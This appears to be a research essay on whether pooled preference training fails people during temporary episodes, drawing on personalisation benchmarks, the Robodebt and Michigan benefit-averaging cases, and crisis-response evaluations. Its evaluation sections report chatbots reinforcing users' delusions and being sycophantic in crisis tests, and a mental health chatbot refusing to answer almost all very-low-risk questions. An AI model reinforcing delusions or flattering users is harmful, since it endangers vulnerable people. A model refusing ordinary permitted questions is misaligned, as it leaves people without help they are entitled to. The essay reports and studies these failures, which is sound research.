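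Many chatbots handle long histories by retrieving the past messages most similar to the current one. When Li and colleagues tried this, all five models they tested became less accurate. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, which was worse than picking at random (22.1%). Someone who asks about a letter from the tax office uses few of the words they used last week to say they had stopped sleeping, so a search for similar text would miss the earlier message that should change the answer.

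### A lasting change is not an episode

In HorizonBench, the latest preference is always the right one. A model could get a perfect score by permanently replacing the old preference as soon as it detected an event. If the person had recurring episodes, that model would keep giving paced answers after they had recovered. A tendency to follow older preferences is a fault when an episode begins but an advantage when it ends, and HorizonBench measures only the fault.

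Participants kept rating, in later surveys, the preferences linked to earlier events, so researchers could use the human data to check how many ratings moved and then moved back. But an episode that began and ended between two surveys would not appear in the data.

Simulated users are also much steadier than people. Harry and Feng gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed written profile of each Chameleon user and had it play that person in the user's three subreddits. In the resulting personality ratings, 91% of the variation was between simulated people, and the share was still 80% when the instructions named the subreddit. Noise lowers the real users' figure of 1%, so comparing it with 91% exaggerates the difference, but even Fleeson's 20–40% is far below 91%. Many of the experiments on personalisation used language models with fixed profiles as users. Such users hardly change from one conversation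 to the next, so their preferences are much easier to learn than a real person's.

### Recognising a good response without producing it

A chatbot can ask when it isn't sure whether someone's needs have changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models do this. In one example, a user says they prefer savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says they have come to enjoy something sweet. The evidence for the savoury preference goes from settled to uncertain to superseded.

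To find out what people want in each case, the researchers first had annotators read 500 dialogues and choose between replies that took different approaches. Annotators chose a reply that simply acted on the preference 90% of the time when it was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, most of their other choices split almost evenly between replies that asked for more information, checked whether the preference still held, or offered several options.

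They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in simulated conversations in five languages. In one test, a model picked the best of four replies, two of which took a suitable approach. In the other, it wrote its own reply and a panel of language models judged the approach.

| Evidence for the preference | Picked a suitable reply | The same, adjusted for guessing | Wrote a suitable reply |
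|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90.3% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 65% | 36.9% |
| Superseded | 83.5% | 67% | 47.9% |

In the last two rows, Dey and colleagues report gaps of 45 and 36 points between how often models recognise a suitable approach and how often they produce one. These gaps are somewhat too large, because a model that guessed would pick a suitable reply half the time. If we assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses, the gaps shrink to about 28 and 19 points, which is still substantial, and the small gap for settled preferences disappears.

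When told which approach to take, the models wrote suitable replies in 95% of turns. Without that instruction, their main approach followed the old preference in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and in 52% when the user had revised it.

Prompting didn't fix this. Giving the models worked examples raised suitability by 4.7 points for superseded preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for settled ones, so the models became more cautious in general, not just when caution was needed. In four smaller open models, internal activity predicted the status of the preference with 80% accuracy, but this information had little connection with the approach the model chose. Training that rewarded this connection produced suitable replies 65.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the best ordinary training. The reward depended on the status of the preference, so a state-invariant score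 could not have provided it.

These findings weaken the argument that one capable shared model is enough, because that argument assumes models use the information they detect. They don't show that pooled training causes the problem. Harry and colleagues suspect that preference training makes models rigid, since the smallest of their three models varied its answers the most. But those models differ in size, data and developer as well as in preference training. Researchers would need to run the same test on one model before and after preference training to determine whether it is the cause.

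### How stated preferences can stay the same while states change

These studies may seem to clash with the PRISM-X finding that 92% of people still endorsed their statements about AI behaviour two years later. The clash disappears if we separate a preference from the response it calls for. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value to someone of response $a$ when they are in state $s$. The best response is then

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a u(a,s)$$

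The function $u$ can stay the same for years while $s$ changes from day to day, and $a^*$ changes with $s$. For example, someone may always want gentleness when overwhelmed but seldom be overwhelmed. A survey of principles measures something about $u$, and personality scores from someone's posts measure something about $s$. Neither measures how often $a^*$ changes, which is what matters for how to treat the person.

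Someone's tone can change a lot without their needs changing. The same person may sound desperate in a forum about depression and businesslike in one about mortgages, but want an official letter explained the same way on both days. Needs can also change without a change in tone. Someone in a severe episode may write an ordinary, polite message because they are too tired to describe how they feel.

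### Separating trait, state and noise

To tell the three apart, researchers need the same people to repeat the same judgement, both within one occasion and across occasions. Suppose person $i$ gives rating $k$ on occasion $j$:

$$y_{ijk} = \tau_i + \sigma_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Two ratings from the same occasion share the person's trait and state, and differ only through error. Two ratings from different occasions share only the trait, if the occasions are far enough apart. Dividing each shared part by the total variance $V$ gives two correlations:

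$$r_{\text{same}} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)+\text{Var}(\sigma)}{V}, \qquad r_{\text{different}} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)}{V}$$

If ratings from the same occasion correlated at 0.8 and ratings from different occasions at 0.5, traits would account for 50% of the variation, states for 30% and noise for 20%. Chameleon and the human study behind HorizonBench provide only the correlation between different occasions.

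The same idea works for preference comparisons. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 70% of them. The split could come from fixed differences between people, as in the first hypothetical town, from changes in each person's state, as in the second, or from plain inconsistency. The table shows how often each rater would choose the same response twice.

| What causes the 70–30 split | Repeated within the hour | Repeated months later |
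|---|---|---|
| People have different, fixed preferences | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone needs B on three days in ten | 100% | 58% |
| Everyone chooses at random with 70–30 odds | 58% | 58% |

Repeating only after months can't distinguish states from noise, and repeating only within the hour can't distinguish states from traits.

Each available study of how consistently people repeat their judgements covers at most one cell of this table. PRISM-X found 69% agreement between participants' ratings and rankings within a single session. This suggests that noise is large even before people's states have had time to change, although some of the disagreement may come from the difference between rating and ranking. HorizonBench participants repeated their ratings after two weeks. After nearly half of the events, two to five of the six linked ratings had moved by at least two points. Of the 160 participants,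 139 reported jobs in data annotation or AI training, the kind of work that produces preference data, but here they were rating their own tastes rather than chatbot answers.

Survey researchers sometimes treat this inconsistency as a limit on how accurately a person's answers can be predicted. Harry and Feng describe a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 83% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. The limit makes sense if people are inconsistent by accident, but if they answered differently because their circumstances had changed, a model that knew about the change could predict their new answers better than their earlier answers do.

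Once researchers have isolated the part of the variation that comes from a person's state, they can ask how much of it people share. If nearly everyone in severe pain needs shorter answers, a pooled model can learn this from other people, provided the pain shows in the text. If pain makes one person want brevity and another want company, the model needs information about the individual. Harry and Feng prove that a simulation based on a fixed profile can't reproduce a person's individual reactions to situations if neither the profile nor the choice of situation carries information about those reactions. The proof relies mostly on this assumption, but the assumption is a useful guide to what a profile should contain. A list of traits fails because it carries no such information, whereas a fixed note such as "on a bad day, give me one step at a time" describes how the person's needs change.

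Measuring individual reactions also takes many surveys. Someone who spends 10% of their time in episodes and completes seven surveys, at times unrelated to the episodes, has a 48% chance of being well for all of them. Checking whether they need the same thing each time requires at least two surveys during episodes, and the chance of getting those is only 15%.

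## What averaging did to people with uneven incomes in automated benefit systems

A person's income can vary as much as their needs, and it is much easier to measure. If an agency replaces someone's fortnightly earnings with an average, anyone with the payslips can calculate the error in dollars. Agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan used averages like this to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of taking benefits they weren't entitled to. These cases show what averaging can do to people whose circumstances change, but they involved no preference comparisons or language models, so they are relevant to chatbots only as far as the analogy holds.

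### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

The Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. Australia pays income support fortnightly. At the time, recipients who worked had to report their earnings each fortnight, and higher earnings reduced that fortnight's payment. The Department of Human Services set out to find people who had reported too little income.

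A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. Its overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describe how the process worked:

1. The tax office supplied the amount that each employer had paid the person during a financial year.
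2. Software compared this amount with the earnings the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the department told the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This period was often the whole year.
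4. Where the averaged amount was higher than the person's reported earnings and would have reduced their benefit, the department treated the difference in benefit as an overpayment. It demanded the money back, and could add a 10% penalty.

The employer's yearly total was often correct, so people confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the department would then average it and might charge them with a debt.

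For years before Robodebt, the department matched its records against tax data but used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department treated the average as evidence of a debt, and recipients had to disprove it. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people to respond online.

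Only about 40% of people contacted the department during the 2015 pilots, so it could have foreseen that it would average earnings in most cases. By late January 2017, it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

### What the inquiries found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Australian law based each payment on the person's actual income in that fortnight, so that help would arrive when they earned little or nothing. Averaging treated people as having income when they had none, which the commission called "essentially unfair".

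Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people it investigated. One official had intentionally misled another department that was preparing the Cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The mathematical error explains only part of what happened, because the scheme might have ended much earlier if officials had been honest about it.

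### Scale and compensation

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, according to Justice Beach's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by reducing their later benefits, taking their tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

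These totals don't measure the size of the averaging error. The debts were unlawful because the government had no proper basis for them, but some recipients may still have misreported their earnings. The government promised to withdraw all debts that rested only on averages and refund what it had collected, whether or not the person had been overpaid.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) approved a first settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and the claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people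 who developed a psychiatric illness after a recipient's death, because many documented deaths are connected to Robodebt claims.

SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for the new settlement. If all of them qualified, they would receive an average of about A$3,500 each after a A$35 million commission for the company that funded the case. The law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page that Services Australia, the department's successor, updated in October 2026. People who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

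### Few recipients had a steady income

Robodebt's averages would have been accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, examined government records for the Royal Commission to find out how many recipients did. He summarised the results in a 2023 article republished by Austaxpolicy. The records covered five types of payment from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Recipients of these payments made up about 91% of the people whose records the department reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

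| Recipients who had some income | Share with a stable income over the year |
|---|---|
| Young people on youth payments | Under 3% |
| Unemployed people on Newstart, and older students on Austudy | About 5% |
| Parents on Parenting Payments | 5% to 10% |

Among people with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their own average by more than A$100, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by more than A$200.

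Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, another 500,000 joined during the year, and 325,000 left. Someone who moved between work and benefits could have had steady pay while working and still had a yearly average that matched none of their fortnights.

Whiteford's figures show that the assumption behind Robodebt was wrong for nearly everyone with earnings, but averaging would not necessarily have given all of these people a false debt. Its effect depends on how a person's earnings vary and how the benefit responds to them.

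### Which incomes produce a false debt

Take an invented benefit that pays 500 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 100. For fortnightly earnings of $y$, the payment is

$$b(y) = \max\Big(0,\; 500 - \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; y-100)\Big)$$

The first 100 of earnings doesn't reduce the payment. Above that, the payment falls steadily until it reaches zero at earnings of 1,100, and further earnings have no effect.

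Suppose everyone in the table reports their earnings correctly, and the agency then replaces each person's actual earnings with their yearly average. The first row covers the 13 fortnights the person spent on benefits. The other rows cover two consecutive fortnights for someone on benefits all year.

| Actual earnings | Average | Correct benefit | Benefit based on the average | Apparent overpayment |
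|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 for 13 fortnights off benefits, then 0 for 13 on them | 550 | 6,500 | 3,575 | 2,925 |
| Alternating 0 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Alternating 300 and 900 | 600 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Alternating 0 and 200 | 100 | 950 | 1,000 | −50 |
| Steady 600 | 600 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The person whose income alternates between 0 and 2,000 would build up a false debt of 5,200 over a year. There is no error for the person who alternates between 300 and 900, although their income also varies a great deal, and the error favours the person who alternates between 0 and 200.

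Jensen's inequality, a basic result in probability, explains why the rows with people on benefits all year differ. It compares the average of a function's results with the function's result at the average. If a curve $f$ bends upwards (mathematicians call it convex), then for a varying quantity $Y$

$$\mathbb{E}[f(Y)] \;\ge\; f(\mathbb{E}[Y])$$

If the curve bends downwards (concave), the inequality is reversed, and if it is a straight line, the two sides are equal.

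The invented benefit rule bends downwards at earnings of 100, where the payment starts to fall, and upwards at 1,100, where it stops falling. Someone who earns 2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the other has 900 of earnings above the upper bend, which don't reduce their benefit. Averaging moves that 900 into the fortnight when they earned nothing, where it reduces the benefit by 450. It also lets them use that fortnight's allowance of 100 in earnings before the benefit falls, which is worth 50, so the net effect is the false debt of 400. Someone who alternates between 0 and 200 crosses only the lower bend and so gains 50. Someone who alternates between 300 and 900 stays on the straight part of the rule, so averaging doesn't change their total benefit.

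These figures offset an apparent overpayment in one fortnight against an apparent underpayment in the next. If the agency counted only the overpayments, the person alternating between 300 and 900 would owe 150 for each pair of fortnights, because they correctly received 400 in the fortnight when they earned 300, but the average implies 250. Ignoring the matching underpayment makes the calculation nonlinear, so averaging can create a debt even where the benefit falls in a straight line as income rises.

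The false debt of 2,925 arises because the agency recalculates only the fortnights when the person claimed benefits, and assigns to them half of the pay from a job that had already ended. If the agency had applied the average to all 26 fortnights, the person would have been entitled to 275 in each, or 7,150 in total, which is 650 more than they received. A false debt would also arise under a benefit rule with no bends, so Jensen's inequality does not explain it.

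Deanna Amato's test case in 2019 led the government to admit that Robodebt was unlawful. Austaxpolicy reports that she worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy. The department spread her pay over all 12 months, as if she had still been earning it while she was a student.

### Michigan treated averages as evidence of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and drew a more serious conclusion, that workers had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. In many cases the agency spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the 13 weeks. If someone earned US$6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would show them earning US$500 a week throughout. They would appear to have hidden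 their wages while claiming.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for 14,454 of those cases. The agency upheld 7,582 of its fraud findings and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter, so averaging played a part in about a third of the 14,454 findings.

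The US Department of Labor had disallowed using averaged wages to show that someone worked in a particular week, so the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Many employers were slow to cooperate. Some claimants whose cases were reversed may have hidden earnings, but the agency had no sound evidence of it.

Staff had been involved to some extent in all 14,454 cases. In 2016, the agency had separately reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated decisions. Human involvement didn't prevent the error, perhaps because a person who sees only a quarterly total can't work out when someone earned the money any better than a computer can.

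The harm also went beyond the money people had to repay. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases and had paid out US$722,093, partly because it had often collected nothing on the penalties. But everyone in those cases had carried an official finding of fraud, some for more than three years.

### Income apportionment, a related error

Australia's benefit agency also made a smaller averaging error in far more cases. Income apportionment spreads the pay on a payslip over the days it covers. When those days fall in two benefit fortnights, some of the income can end up in the wrong one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigated the practice. His *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023) gives the example of a casual worker who earns A$1,120 in one benefit fortnight and A$280 in the next. A single payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days, seven in each fortnight. Apportionment assigns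 A$700 to each, moving A$420 into the fortnight when the person earned less.

This shift can change the benefit even though the total income is the same. In *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, Klapdor applied the payment rules of March 2020 to a similar example. The person's reported earnings gave a benefit of A$526.50 over two fortnights, while the apportioned earnings gave A$463.80. A review that used apportionment would have given this person a false debt of A$62.70.

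Anderson distinguishes apportionment from Robodebt. Apportionment spread pay over a payslip period, typically between a week and a month, while Robodebt used yearly income. Apportionment could lead to underpayments as well as overpayments. He also accepts that the officials who used apportionment had genuinely misunderstood the law, whereas those behind Robodebt knew it needed a change in legislation.

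Anderson found that the practice had gone on since at least 2003, and officials have since said that it dates back to at least 1991. It ended in December 2020, when the law began to count income in the fortnight when the employer paid it. Klapdor cites a government estimate that the practice could affect 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion. In a submission to parliament, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, Anderson (2025) gives slightly higher figures of 5.5 million debts and 3 million people, and says people had already repaid about 97% of the debts.

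According to the same submission, samples suggested that only 37% of the debts would stay the same if officials recalculated them. Most of the recalculations produced a lower debt, and a few showed that the government owed the person money. But officials could recalculate only a small proportion of the sampled cases, so these results may not represent the rest.

Even after officials accepted that the old method was unlawful, it was unclear what should replace it. A tribunal disagreed with the government's reading of the income rules, and the Federal Court sided with the government on 15 July 2025. In December the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) retrospectively validated most past uses of apportionment, for income earned between July 1991 and December 2020. The Act expressly leaves out Robodebt. For new decisions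 about old income, it sets an order of preference:

1. Use the benefit period when the person earned the income, if the records show it.
2. Otherwise, spread the income over the period the payslip covers.
3. If that period is also unknown, use the benefit period when the person received the money.

The Act also lets people with affected debts apply for a payment, which the government had said would be up to A$600. Anderson warned that the bill did not appear to address criminal convictions based on miscalculated debts. In November 2023, two people were still serving custodial sentences in cases that involved apportionment.

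### What preference training has in common with these systems

The agencies averaged people's earnings and then applied the benefit rule. Preference training does this in the opposite order, because the S-shaped curve that links strength of preference to choices shapes each vote before developers pool them. In both cases, the order affects the result. For the person with the official letters, at a consistency of $\beta = 10$, the brisk response wins 56% of the pooled votes, but it would win only 41% if we averaged the person's preferences before applying the curve.

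The missing dates are an even closer parallel. A yearly income total doesn't show when someone earned the money, and a preference comparison usually doesn't show what state the rater was in, although the prompt sometimes gives a clue. When a chatbot gives someone the brisk answers they chose on ordinary days during an episode, it makes the same kind of mistake as a department that attributes pay from a woman's full-time job to the months when she was a student.

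Robodebt used only each person's own records and still got their circumstances wrong, so it resembles a personal profile more than a pooled model. This supports the objection that personalisation can fail people by averaging their own good and bad periods. But unlike most AI developers, the department already had the information it needed to avoid the error. It held a report of the person's earnings for each fortnight, and chose to rely on a figure that didn't show when the money was earned.

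An overall check can miss the problem in both settings. A person's yearly income could be correct to the dollar while the income for every fortnight was wrong, just as a chatbot can satisfy someone on average while failing them in every episode. The comparison is weaker on who is harmed, because averaging caused no error for people with low but steady earnings, while pooled preference training can also fail someone whose needs are unusual but never change.

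### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of Robodebt's harm came from the government acting on the averages by demanding money, adding penalties and sending debt collectors. If it had used the averages only to decide whom to investigate, as it had used mismatches before, a wrong average would usually have led to some questions and no debt. A chatbot company can't take someone's tax refund, and a dissatisfied user can usually go elsewhere. A chatbot's bad answer can still do serious harm in a crisis, but we can't infer from Robodebt how often that happens.

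A chatbot user can also correct a mistake during the conversation. The person with the letters can write "that's too much at once" and get a shorter answer within seconds. Robodebt recipients had a right to correct the department's figures, but using it could mean finding payslips from years before. A right to object protects people only if they can manage the effort. Someone in a severe episode may find even one sentence too much to write, or may blame themselves for not understanding the answer. We can't estimate how common this would be from the low response to Robodebt's letters, because many recipients had moved or never saw the letter.

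The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency record circumstances that affect someone's ability to respond, and not let the record of a vulnerability expire automatically. It said staff should remove the record only when the person, or evidence about them, confirms that the problem is over. This would protect someone whose episode lasts longer than expected. It would help less with recurring episodes, because once staff had removed the record, someone would have to notice the next episode and enter it again.

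The biggest difference is that benefit law defines a correct answer. With someone's payslips for a fortnight, anyone can use the rules to calculate what that person should have received and how far the actual payment was off. Nobody has a legal right to a paced answer from a chatbot, and several different answers may serve the same person equally well. No official record could supply real values for the letters example, so researchers would have to observe how well different answers work for the same person, both during an episode and outside it.

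## How to test whether people are served worse during an episode

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well a chatbot serves people during an episode and at other times. The closest evidence comes from tests of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. That is only one kind of episode, but it is the kind AI companies study most.

### How often crises appear

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, put the numbers at about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can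 change the estimates a lot.

These figures count only emergencies visible in the text, and they cover just one week. Many more people may have an episode at some point in a year.

### Tests of crisis responses

OpenAI and Anthropic both report large improvements on their own tests. The table gives the share of responses that each company judged appropriate.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
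|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 92% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| OpenAI: hard conversations about suicide and self-harm | 77% (same) | 91% (same) |
| Anthropic: single messages showing clear risk | 97.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 98.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Anthropic: longer conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% (same) | 86% (same) |
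| Anthropic: continuing a real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% (same) | 91% (same) |

OpenAI picked cases that were likely to go wrong, and says its error rates don't represent normal traffic. The standard for judging OpenAI's responses is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a larger independent test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a user asked for practical help, such as with a farewell note. Transluce's chief scientist told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models often miss the distress in such requests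 and help with the task. The person with the official letters is in a similar situation, asking about a deadline without ever mentioning being unwell.

None of these tests compares a crisis with an ordinary day. *K-Bench* comes closest. In it, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated conversations and scored each one on the same 100-point scale. The average score was 96.81 when the risk was low and 96.38 when danger was imminent. Of the 125 configurations, 84 did worse in the imminent cases, but Vowels and colleagues warn against concluding that severity lowers scores uniformly.

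The small difference is only mildly reassuring. Most of the scale measures things nearly every model does well, such as sounding supportive. Scores for asking about the risk, the part that separated the models, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The low-risk and high-risk patients were also different simulated people, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one person's condition worsens.

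### Graders who know the user's circumstances

A grader who sees only the conversation may approve an answer that is wrong for the person who asked. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Safe for Whom?*. They based questions about health and money on Reddit posts, removed any details about the person asking, and gave the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then graded each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific user whose profile it could read. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles.

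For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the grader saw the user's profile. For users with low vulnerability, scores stayed the same or rose slightly, so the profiles didn't make the grader harsher for everyone.

A second experiment tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. Even with five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose to just under 4, still about a point below the score from a grader without the profile. Results did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those users said they would most likely share, partly because the two lists largely overlapped.

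This is good evidence that researchers evaluating episodes should tell graders about the episode. The size of the effect is less certain, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's grades against those of human experts. Their profiles also list mostly stable facts, such as income and debt, so the experiment compares different people rather than the same person during and outside an episode.

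### A bad crisis response does not identify its cause

Even if chatbots respond badly in a crisis, pooled training may not be the reason. Anthropic says it trains Claude for these conversations on a mixture of human preference data and material based on its own ideas about Claude's character. A failure could come from either part, or from how the two interact. OpenAI's improvement from 27% to 92% came after it wrote detailed guides to good responses and trained on them. This shows targeted training can fix many failures, but the earlier model might have failed because of pooled ratings or because it hadn't been trained to respond to mania.

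Product choices matter too. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between testing models through a company's API and through its chat app. Pooled training can't explain a difference between two ways of reaching the same model.

Testing models on conversations selected because they went badly can also mislead. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and had current models write the next reply. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original transcripts did, but so did GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals. Because Moore and colleagues had chosen conversations that went badly, a second attempt by the same model was likely to look better. The replay also lacked the memory and hidden instructions of the original app.

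Good results in crises don't show that pooling people's preferences is harmless, because companies now train specifically for suicide and psychosis and may do nothing similar for a migraine or a month without pay. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in knowledge about other mental health conversations.

### The episode gap

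To find out whether an episode makes the service worse, we need to compare each person with themselves. Let $V_i(s)$ be person $i$'s average outcome in state $s$ with the answers the chatbot gives, and $V_i^*(s)$ the average outcome they would have with the best available answers. The episode gap is

$$G_i = \big[V_i(\text{ordinary}) - V_i(\text{episode})\big] - \big[V_i^*(\text{ordinary}) - V_i^*(\text{episode})\big]$$

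The first bracket measures how much worse outcomes are during an episode than on ordinary days. The second measures how much worse they would be even with the best answers, because the illness or the lost income causes some of the loss. If the best answers would achieve 0.8 on ordinary days but only 0.5 during an episode, both brackets would equal 0.3 for a chatbot that always gave them, and its episode gap would be zero.

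In the letters example, the best answer scores 0.8 in both states, so the second bracket is zero. The gap is 0.8 if the model always gives the brisk response A and −0.05 if it always gives the paced response B, because B is slightly worse than the best answer on ordinary days.

A chatbot can also close the gap by getting worse on ordinary days. One that was useless in both states of the letters example would have a gap of zero. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *Beyond Simulations*. They tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where several of them work, on questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of the high-risk questions and all of the very-low-risk ones. Ash directly answered none of the high-risk questions, but only 5% of the very-low-risk ones. Researchers should therefore report how far the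 answers in each state fall short of the best available answer, as well as the gap between the two states.

The best available answer is hard to identify. Researchers can have people try several answers in each state and take the highest-rated one, but that exaggerates how good the best answer is, because random error often raises the top rating. If two answers are equally good and the ratings have a random error of 0.2, the higher-rated one will look about 0.11 better than it is. Ratings are probably noisier during episodes, which would inflate the gap. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the top answer with one set of ratings and scoring it with another.

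### What an overall success rate hides

Suppose 90% of ordinary conversations and 60% of episode conversations go well, and episodes make up 5% of the total. The overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 90\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 88.5\%$$

A chatbot that succeeded 88.5% of the time in both states would get the same result. Now suppose an update raises success on ordinary days to 91% and cuts it during episodes to 45%. The overall rate rises to 88.7%, so a developer watching only that number would release the update.

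Measuring the episode rate takes a lot of data. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points around 60%, the number of episode conversations needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 369$$

If 5% of conversations take place during an episode, finding 369 of them would take a random sample of about 7,400. Rarer episodes require a much larger sample. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 369 such messages would take a random sample of about 3.7 million.

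Crises are rare even in conversations with a mental health app. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with one such app, Ash, and found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. They report this as 0.38% of the sessions an AI judge had flagged, which implies about 790 flagged sessions. Their method could not count cases the judge missed, and it recorded whether crisis resources appeared, not whether the person was better off.

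Using software to find episodes would reduce the cost but make the difference look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of episode conversations and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. More than half of the flagged conversations would then be ordinary. About 76% of flagged conversations would go well, compared with 90% of the rest, so a true difference of 30 points would appear to be about 13.

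Recruiting people who expect to have episodes and following them would be more efficient. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers seeking grants, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with long conversations. A hundred conversations during episodes would give a margin of error of about 10 points, which is narrow enough to detect a 30-point difference but too wide to compare two similar models.

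### A study that could isolate pooling

Researchers studying the cause would need to train their own models, because companies' models differ in too many ways. The study could run in two phases.

In the first phase, participants would compare pairs of answers to everyday requests, on ordinary days and during episodes, and report their state each time. The pairs would have to include answers that differ in pace and length. Researchers would then train three models from the same starting point on the same comparisons:

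- The unlabelled model would learn from the comparisons alone, as in ordinary pooled training.
- The labelled model would also see a short note with each comparison, giving the rater's state.
- The shuffled model would see the same notes attached to the wrong comparisons, so it would read equally long prompts without learning anything true about states.

In the second phase, participants would use the models for their own requests without knowing which one they were using. The software would pick a model at random for each conversation. In half of the conversations, it would also give the model the person's current state.

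If the models do badly in episodes without being told the person's state, the conversations that include the note can help explain why. If the labelled model does much better than the unlabelled one in those conversations, leaving states out of the training data caused part of the gap. If both do well, pooled training did no lasting damage, and the chatbot only needed information about the person's state. If both do badly, something else is the cause, perhaps the answers that raters had to choose from. Comparing the labelled model with the shuffled one tests whether the labelled model benefits from true information or just from practice with notes. But false notes may teach a model to ignore all notes, so beating only the shuffled model would prove little.

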